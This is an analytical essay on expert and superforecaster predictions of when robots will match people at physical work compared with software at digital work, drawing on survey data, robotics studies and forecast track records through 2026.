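In the 2023 survey, the four physical tasks rank 24th, 29th, 31st and 36th of 39 by forecast date. Four tasks picked at random would all rank 24th or later only about once in 45 tries, so respondents do seem to have expected robots to lag. But they expected wiring a house, the last of the physical tasks, to come before writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference (2042), proving publishable theorems (2045) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (2050).

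The forecast dates for the easiest and hardest physical tasks are at least ten years apart, which is more than the typical difference between physical and digital tasks. A robot that folds clothes repeats a few movements at a table. One that wires a house has to complete a long job in a building it has never seen, and its mistakes may be hidden behind a wall. Forecasts for digital tasks span a similar range, from writing a sorting program to doing original mathematics. The length and variety of a task are therefore a better guide to its forecast date than whether it is physical.

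Four tasks hand-picked by the organisers are weak evidence for any general rule. Few employers would pay for one of them, running a race. The gap between physical and digital work might have been larger or smaller if the list had included plumbing, nursing care and fruit picking instead of running and LEGO.

### The order reversed after 2016

In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant before computers could write a good school essay or simple Python code, such as a short sorting program. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents gave machines an even chance of folding laundry within 5.6 years, and expected the code to take 8.2 years and the essay 9.6.

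The 2016 and 2023 surveys share 32 tasks, three of them physical. When the tasks are ranked from earliest expected date to latest, the laundry task was about 3rd in 2016, the LEGO task about 13th and the race 25th. In 2023 they ranked 22nd, 27th and 29th. Ranks are a fairer comparison than years here because respondents in 2023 could not give a date that had already passed.

Comparing the same tasks gives a rough measure of the gap between physical and digital forecasts. In 2016, experts expected the median physical task (LEGO) in 8.4 years and the median digital task in 9.6, about a year later. In 2023, they put the even-chance date for the median digital task, translating speech with the help of subtitled films, at 2028 or earlier. For LEGO, still the median physical task, the date was between 2030 and 2033. The median physical task was now expected at least two years after the digital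 one, and possibly five or more.

The 2016 figures are noisy because only 28 to 35 people answered each of the three physical questions, compared with around 250 per task in 2023. Zhang and colleagues found researchers more optimistic about the LEGO task in 2019 than in 2016, but by 2023 the forecast date was much later than in 2016. Any single task is weak evidence, but the forecasts for all three moved later relative to those for the digital tasks between 2016 and 2023.

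One likely cause is that respondents had seen software advance faster than robots. Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 forecasts with what AI could do in February 2023 and judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding but more slowly in robotics and games. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* made a similar comparison and listed all three physical tasks as not yet achieved.

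The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys fits this explanation. The average wait for the three physical tasks fell by about 1.3 years, roughly the time that had passed, so the average predicted date barely changed. The waits for language and speech tasks fell by twice as much. Running was an exception among the physical tasks. Its wait fell by 3.5 years, while the predicted dates for laundry and LEGO moved slightly later.

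Respondents' expected waits for two physical tasks changed little between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. The wait for machines that could replace truck drivers went from 11 years to about 12, and the wait for machines that could fold laundry went from 5.6 years to about five. Over the same period, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes both tasks, fell from 45 years to 24.

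A shift in the HLMI date does not necessarily carry over to physical work, whether respondents had changed their minds about the hardest mental tasks or only revised their general impression of AI. The wait for HLMI fell by a quarter between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If the wait for house wiring had fallen by the same proportion, its date would have moved from 2040 to about 2037, but the forecasts for trucks and laundry give little reason to think it did.

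### Drivers, salespeople and surgeons

Respondents in 2023 expected machines to replace retail salespeople and truck drivers by around 2035, about 12 years before they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They expected surgeons to be replaced after HLMI, and AI researchers, the only one of the four groups whose work is done entirely at a computer, later still.

This order was the same wherever the respondents came from. The 2016 survey gives separate forecasts by the region where people took their first degree:

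| Years from 2016 until a 50% chance | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |

Each group expected machines to replace surgeons at least three decades before replacing AI researchers. This may be partly because the respondents were AI researchers themselves, who knew the hard parts of their own job but probably had only a rough idea of what a surgeon does when an operation goes wrong. Surgeons might well predict the opposite order.

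The table also shows that people can disagree widely about AI in general and still agree about a particular job. North American respondents expected HLMI 44 years later than Asian respondents, but their dates for truck driving differed by less than six months. Their dates for surgeons and retail salespeople differed by about ten years. Companies were already testing self-driving vehicles on public roads in 2016, so both groups had much the same evidence about truck driving.

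The gap between the forecasts for automating surgery and AI research has since narrowed. From 2022 to 2023, the expected time until automation fell by about 22 years for AI research and about six for surgery. Researchers seem to have become less sure that surgeons' work would be automated before their own, though the margins of error on both changes are wide.

Respondents also expect machines to match people at a whole job later than at its physical tasks. They expect a robot to fold laundry as well as a clothing-store employee a few years before machines can do the job of a retail salesperson. The salesperson also has to deal with customers, find stock and notice shoplifters, and the machine has to do all of it more cheaply than a person would. A robot that folds shirts perfectly in 2029 would therefore not show that the forecast for shop work was too late.

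### The digital side in 2026

Software forecasts have become much more specific since 2023, which makes the robot forecasts look dated. In the spring of 2026, participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median year by which they saw a 50% chance of this was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

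The experts' forecast for 2030 may be cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task a model could complete at that success rate took 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If the length kept doubling at that pace, about every seven months, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

The ESPAI's gap of two to five years is a better-founded measure of how far robots lag than the ten years between the forecasts for a day's programming (2030) and wiring a house (2040). The ESPAI's gap comes from a single survey with one format for every task. The 2030 and 2040 forecasts come from different groups, who answered two and a half years apart about jobs of different lengths. The 2030 forecast also requires success 80% of the time, while the 2040 forecast specifies no success rate.

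Surveys that ask about software and robots together can't measure the gap between them. Karger and colleagues offered economists and others three scenarios for 2030, and in the most advanced one AI surpassed people at most cognitive *and* physical tasks. Someone who expected excellent software but clumsy robots had to choose the scenario that seemed least wrong, and that choice doesn't show which half they doubted. The 2030 scenarios in *Introducing LEAP* have the same problem.

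### What stands in for a date for embodied AGI

The ESPAI doesn't ask about embodied AGI, meaning a robot that handles varied, open-ended work about as well as a person. The nearest substitute is its question about HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better than people, including physical ones. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey's forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

Taken literally, the HLMI date is an upper limit on the date for physical work. If there is a 50% chance that machines can do everything by 2042, the chance that they can do all physical tasks by then must be at least 50%. But the HLMI date doesn't show how far robots lag behind software, because people who disagree about robots can give the same date. Suppose one respondent gives an 80% chance that machines will do all digital work by 2042 and, if they do, a 62.5% chance that they will do all physical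 work too. The chance of both is 50%. It is also 50% for a respondent who gives an 80% chance for physical work and, if machines can do that, a 62.5% chance for digital work.

Using HLMI in this way has two further problems. HLMI could arrive through thousands of specialised machines, one for laundry and another for wiring, without any robot that can do both. Some respondents also may not have thought about robots. Grace and colleagues write in their January 2024 preprint that, judging from their tests of the questions, people may think of physical manipulation when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. For those people, the HLMI date is a forecast about software, so it doesn't give a latest date for robots. This misreading might also partly explain why dates for full automation of labour are so much later than dates for HLMI.

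In October 2026, the forecasts for Metaculus' two AGI questions, only one of which requires a robot, were just over three years apart. The ESPAI tasks gave a similar gap of two to five years. Both gaps are between fairly simple demonstrations, so they may only mean that forecasters expect the first impressive robots soon after the first impressive software. They are poor evidence about when robots could take on most manual jobs.

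The ESPAI's robot dates also come from people who mostly don't build robots. The organisers recruit from general AI and machine-learning venues, none of which is a dedicated robotics conference. When the 2023 survey expanded from two venues to six, researchers from the added venues gave dates within three months of the others' for the six physical milestones that Grace and colleagues compared. This shows that the choice among AI venues matters little, but not how roboticists would answer. In Walsh's 2017 survey, roboticists expected human-level AI only four years later than AI researchers did. Grace and colleagues cited that result in their 2017 paper on the 2016 survey as a sign that their own sample was not unusual, but they warned that groups of experts might still differ on other questions. Roboticists could easily agree with AI researchers on 2061 for human-level AI and disagree on when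 robots will be able to do laundry.

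## Why physical work is expected later, and how long the delay might last

The oldest explanation for why robots lag behind software comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox and usually explain it by evolution. Animals have been seeing, walking and grasping for many millions of years, and natural selection has made brains so good at these skills that people hardly notice using them. As a result, people can't explain to a programmer how they catch a falling cup. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and consciously and can describe the steps.

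The evolutionary explanation fits chess better than it fits the progress of the past fifteen years. Recognising faces is a very old skill, yet software could do it long before it could write a decent essay. Language is a much newer skill, yet programmers struggled with it for decades. Software became good at both once researchers could train neural networks on huge collections of photographs or text, so the paradox may partly reflect which skills people happen to have recorded. If the main problem is a lack of recorded movement, the lag in robotics should shrink as companies record more of it, but if movement is hard in itself, the lag should last a long time.

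### The missing data

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of people steering robots by remote control held about one year of activity and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

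Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, means this as an argument that remote control, or teleoperation, is too slow a way to reach general-purpose robots, not as a forecast. He expects them eventually. With teleoperation, a person has to guide the robot through folding a towel hundreds of times. Simulation is much faster and works well for flying and walking, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because a grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover the exact position of someone's fingers from a flat picture.

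His own answer is to use robots for narrow jobs now and save the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. The machines combine machine learning with conventional engineering, and people step in when a machine drops something. The weakness of this approach is that the data lacks variety, since it covers parcels but not objects like bedsheets or shirt buttons.

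Datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, or about 11 years. The review *Physical AI* (2026) cites 270,000 hours (31 years) for GEN-0, a model that the start-up Generalist AI released in November 2025. Five months later, the company had passed half a million hours (57 years) for GEN-0's successor, GEN-1. If its data kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100,000 years in about 2031. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and recording that much data (876 million hours) would cost nearly $9 billion at $10 an hour. But the calculation shows how much Goldberg's figure depends on a constant rate of collection.

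Most of the new hours, however, are recordings of people, which are not quite what he was counting. Generalist AI records people wearing cheap sensors during ordinary activities, then adds about one hour of robot data for each task. Early results on whether human recordings can replace robot data are fairly good. *EgoScale* (2026) found that a model's error fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the hours of first-person human video, and that robots performed better as the error fell. The paper reports no diminishing returns, but on that scale each equal improvement still takes more data than the last. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours brings one improvement, the next equal one takes 2,000 extra hours and the one after that 4,000. *UniWAM* (2026) found that human data made robots worse when the datasets were small, and may help only in large ones.

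Other studies find that robots improve steadily with more data. Most of them use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose as real-world training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three kinds of robot. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law, shrinking by a fixed factor each time the data grew by a fixed factor. *Physical AI* warns that controlled studies are still rare, and that tens or hundreds of trials leave wide margins of error around every success rate.

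Even a dependable power law can be expensive. Suppose that quadrupling the data halves the failure rate. Going from 90% success to 99% then takes 100 times as much data, and going on to 99.9% takes another 100 times. Precision may cost more still. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested three tasks, including inserting a peg, and found that the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate follows

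log *N* = *a* + *b*/(*P* − *c*)

where *P* is the required precision, *c* is a limit that depends on the system, and *a* and *b* are constants. Halving the distance to the limit doubles the last term. If that term multiplies the data tenfold at one distance, it multiplies it a hundredfold at half the distance and ten-thousandfold at a quarter. More data of the same kind would never get a robot past *c*. It would need better sensors or motors, or a different method.

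### Touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data to train humanoid robots, however much they gather. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them. Telephone engineers, for example, had found which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, send or play back touch, yet Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots largely on video of people's hands.

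Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" that within decades they will do people's manual jobs equally well and more cheaply. His evidence includes how much people rely on touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do most of the people who disagree with him.

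The woman in the match experiment did light the match, which suggests that fingertip touch made her faster but wasn't essential, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. Binder (2026) similarly notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

Robots without a sense of touch have also done more than Brooks's essay would suggest. He cites a colleague's list of fifteen challenges for a humanoid "Olympics", all of them easy for an eight-year-old. Three months later, the start-up Physical Intelligence announced in "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics" that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation challenges. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a newer general model from the company made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a shirt inside out about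 as well as versions specially trained for each task. It used cameras, joint positions and simple two-fingered grippers. This is good evidence that vision can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks allowed, but weaker evidence that it can do so in tying a fishing fly or finding a vein, where the hand blocks the view.

### What robots can do in unfamiliar places

A home robot is of limited use if it works only where it was trained, so the most informative tests change the building, the objects or the task. *π0.5* (April 2025) reported that a robot could put dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket in three real homes that were not in its training data. Two larger tests followed in 2026. Sunday Robotics tested its wheeled robot Memo on laundry (News Anyway, *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success*, 2026). Figure sent humanoids into 30 homes around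 San Francisco, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job (Market Business News, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

| Model | Task | Success rate | What was new to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, April 2026 | Tasks in its training data | Often above 90% | Not the task |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Tasks, or pairings of task and robot, missing from its training data | 60–80% | The task, or that task on that robot |
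| GEN-1, April 2026 | Folding boxes, packing phones, servicing robot vacuums | 99% | Little, after an hour of robot data per task |
| ACT-2 (Sunday), July 2026 | Folding laundry | 99.1% | The home and the garments |
| Helix 2.5 (Figure), September 2026 | Tidying a living room, folding towels, making beds | 56% | The home and its objects |

All of these numbers come from the developers. Figure's test has the clearest design. Its robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) under blind evaluation, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. An otherwise identical model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9%. That comparison is better evidence that human data helps than a single success rate would be. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the work is still unreviewed.

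The two home trials also show uneven progress. Sunday's robot folds laundry almost perfectly in strangers' homes, but the company doesn't yet consider it reliable at vacuuming, fastening zips or making coffee. The laundry result comes close to the milestone surveyed researchers expected around 2029, although the survey question also required the robot to fold as fast as a shop employee.

Physical Intelligence also tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a large pair of industrial arms, though it only had data of smaller arms folding clothes. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The teleoperators were working through an awkward machine, so the result doesn't show that the model folds shirts as well as people do by hand. Longer unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer,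 were too complex for a single command, and someone had to talk the robot through the steps. The company could then use those instructions to train the robot to do the job alone.

Robots can perform much worse in independent tests. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost test that other laboratories can reproduce, an older learning method succeeded in 18% of trials on familiar tasks (about 9 of 50) and 8% on altered ones (about 3 of 40). With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

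The most surprising recent result is in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Performance on precision tasks also rose sharply after a flat year. Large language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed to control robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow, that the best models are the most expensive, and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The three-month gain may not be typical, because two unusually strong models came out in that period, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in digital AI does little for robots.

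### Reliability over a long job

A success rate that is high for one movement can be far too low for a day's work. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
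| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Correcting mistakes changes the result, as it does in LeCun's version of this argument for text. A robot that notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, and completes about 90% of the 100-step jobs. GEN-1 shows some of this ability. When it loses its grip on a washer, it may put the part down and pick it up again, or use its other hand. But some physical mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone the way software can restore the previous version of a file.

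GEN-1's 99% success rate applies to whole tasks, which is much better than 99% per step. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, so a robot working continuously would attempt about 300 boxes an hour and fail on about three. Ambi's sorting machines also drop a package a few times an hour, and customers accept this because a person can pick it up. One worker could look after many such machines. Nobody would accept three failures an hour from a robot that lifts patients out of bed. Because physical jobs differ in the error rates they can tolerate, their automation is likely to be spread over many years.

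### Cost and manufacturing

Brooks thinks that robots won't become exponentially cheaper as computers did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines able to lift what people lift might shrink to a quarter of their present size and price at best. This matters less if robots are already cheap enough. Binder cites a child-sized humanoid that sells for about $13,500, and calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. At half a person's speed, for 40 hours a week, it would take 50 weeks. This leaves out repairs, computing and supervision, but the price of the body doesn't look like the main obstacle. (A cheap robot may of course be too weak or fragile for the job.)

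Production is slower to change. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any reducers. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. If capable robots caused a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

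Building a billion robots at 10 million a year would take a century. That wouldn't change most of the survey forecasts, because they concern when robots could do a job, not when they would be widely used. Slow manufacturing is a strong reason to expect people to still work as plumbers long after the first robot plumber, but only an indirect reason to expect that first robot later.

### A few years or a few decades

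People who expect a short delay think that AI able to do research would itself solve the remaining problems in robotics. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could already operate a robot. Operators have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so the hardware can do skilled work under competent control. Using data on 402 American industries, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Starting from today's factories, the first doubling of overall production would take several years.

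Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar rate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. In their account, AI first directs human workers, who do the physical work until robot factories can reproduce themselves about once a year. The *AI 2027* scenario is faster still. Superintelligent AI designs new robots, companies convert car factories, and output is on course for a million robots of various kinds a month by the middle of 2028. That is 12 million a year, above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids more than two years later, though they assumed ordinary human managers.

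Binder's argument is partly true by definition. Steering a robot from another room is a remote job, so an AI that can't do it hasn't met his standard for AGI. An AI might automate programming, law and most research without being able to control a robotic hand in real time, in which case his argument couldn't be used to predict when capable robots will arrive. The claim that such an AI could develop good robots is separate, and depends on how much of the development work has to happen in the physical world.

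Brooks expects years of research, then years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and years more before customers get anything useful. Goldberg thinks real experience has to come from real robots. An AI that thinks faster can design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but it cannot make cloth fall faster or a gearbox wear out sooner.

Some of this work can happen in parallel, however. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours for one robot and two and a half hours for a hundred. More robots would also close Goldberg's data gap faster. The 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 would need just over six years of continuous work to record 100,000 years of data, and a million robots would need about five weeks. The recordings would have to be varied and useful, which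 is difficult while most humanoids can do little real work. But collecting the data depends largely on how many robots are built, and manufacturing delays of the kind Denain and Rivière describe last years rather than decades.

The delay between AI that can do research and a robot that can do most manual jobs therefore seems more likely to last a few years than several decades. The case for a long delay rests mostly on robots' limited sense of touch and the difficulty of making them almost perfectly reliable, and nobody yet knows whether better control can make up for crude hands on either. It is much easier to defend a longer wait before there are enough robots to do the world's physical work.

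Repeating Figure's trial in new homes, with independent judges and household jobs that the company had not trained for, would help show which view is right. Success rates above 95% within a year or two, with little new robot data for each job, would favour a short delay. A short delay would also look more likely if language models kept getting better at controlling robots without robot-specific training, or if gripping skills learned in an AI-designed simulator worked on real robot hands. A long delay would look more likely if AI automated most digital research while robots improved only on tasks for which companies had collected large amounts of data, as may have happened with laundry. It would look more likely still if failure rates stopped falling as data grew and only robots with a good sense of touch improved further.

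## How accurate the forecasts have been so far

Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 or 2047 yet, but forecasters have made many smaller predictions since 2016 about benchmarks, single tasks and particular machines, and some of those dates have passed. Software progress mostly came sooner than researchers and superforecasters expected, and somewhat later than company heads expected. Many of the early dates for robots were too optimistic.

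### The milestones of 2016

The 2016 ESPAI forecasts can be checked over the longest period. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrow milestones, and for 20 of them the 50% date fell within ten years, so those dates had passed by the summer of 2026. Eighteen of the 20 are digital tasks, and the other two are folding laundry and assembling LEGO. The table shows four of the digital tasks, plus two mathematics milestones whose 50% dates are still decades away.

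| Digital milestone | Expected wait in 2016 | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 years | Start of 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 years | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human benchmark on all 57 standard games in 2020 |
| Write simple Python code | 8.2 years | 2024 | Chatbots could do this by the end of 2022 |
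| Write a good school history essay | 9.6 years | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam student mathematics contest | 33.8 years | 2050 | AI had almost certainly passed this level by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 years | 2059 | AI partly met this in 2026 |

Respondents' forecasts were too late by between a few months and about five years on the nearer tasks, and by decades in mathematics. The AI systems of 2026 have gone beyond the Putnam contest, whose problems have known solutions, and settled questions that no mathematician could. It is harder to judge whether the last milestone has been met, because the machine must also come up with the theorems, and most of the famous results of 2026 answer questions that people had posed.

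The two mathematics rows are a biased sample of long-range forecasts. In 2026, a forecast for 2050 can have been proven wrong only if the milestone has already arrived. If respondents were far too optimistic about another distant milestone, such as replacing surgeons by 2053, nobody will know until that date has passed. Any list of long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore make forecasters look too cautious.

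The 20 milestones whose forecast dates have passed are a better test, since those forecasts could have been too early or too late, but several are hard to judge. For example, a phone-banking system, expected in 2024, had to work "without annoying customers more than humans", which depends on the bank and the customer. The poker and Atari programs arrived earlier than expected, but Levermore found in 2023 that progress in games overall was slower than expected.

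### Superforecasters and experts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, including AI. It had 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes when the institute scored them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes.

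| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who gives a 2.3% probability to each of 43 different events should expect about one of them to happen, so one such surprise doesn't make the forecast absurd. Four surprises in the same direction look worse. If the outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of language models led to all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

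Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own field. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

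LEAP began in 2025, and its members have already underestimated AI progress too. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on it in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the set of problems keeps changing.

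Todd was more optimistic than most of his fellow panel members. In August 2025 he forecast that AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Some of that rise may come from a change to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and a model can't get full marks if the answer key is wrong. But the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the 54-point rise.

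Forecasters also underestimated how quickly METR's time horizon would grow. Most expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but Todd writes that models got there in April. LEAP's starting figure for 20 April was 1.5 hours, so he may be using the model's release date rather than the date METR published its measurement. In October, his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked about right.

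One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but too low on computer use (forecast 60%, result 72.6%) and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (forecast 62%, result 82%). The FrontierMath forecast is a useful check on the LEAP results because it shows that people could predict the same benchmark well, although some of these forecasters had probably seen the early result for OpenAI's o3 model, which had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

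Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts of progress being too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also assumed that every percentage point on a benchmark takes the same amount of progress. On the curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain should have led him to expect a large one later. Both mistakes cause small errors over one year and large errors over five, which fits the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

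### The unsolved problem expected in 2054

The biggest miss so far is in mathematics. Todd reports that respondents to the December 2024 ESPAI expected AI to solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The previous year's respondents had said 2050, so the date seems to have moved later in the last survey before AI apparently solved such a problem.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a proof that an idealised fluid can start out moving smoothly and still reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI says about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof. It came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

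The result still lacks formal recognition. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay institute called the problem "apparently" settled three days later and promised an unhurried review. The institute can't confirm the result before the autumn of 2028, because its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows, but the proof leaves the case without a force open. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

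Stronger evidence came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if several independent checking programs all had unnoticed bugs.

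In October OpenAI also claimed to have solved the first half of a third Millennium problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists convened by the company accepted the claim on 10 November. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guessed that the second half is "pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

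The ESPAI forecast was for AI working without human help, but Alpöge worked with Claude. He said that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Navier–Stokes proof fits the forecast's wording better, but more of it remains to be checked. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, also asked whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts for that proof. OpenAI denies that it did.

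A strict judge could therefore wait before calling the 2054 forecast wrong, though it would be surprising if it proved right. LEAP's version is easier to grade. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve *or substantially help to solve* a Millennium problem by 2040. The Riemann proof meets that description about fourteen years before the deadline. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027.

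### Company heads and *AI 2027*

In October 2026 Todd compared about eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

He chose which forecasts to compare, and he was one of the forecasters. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a good chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that the cautious forecasters did worst supports his own view. But he lists his own failures, and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also ranks superforecasters below experts on AI.

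His comparison includes revenue, which, unlike a benchmark score, AI developers can't raise by training a model on the test. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario put the largest company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

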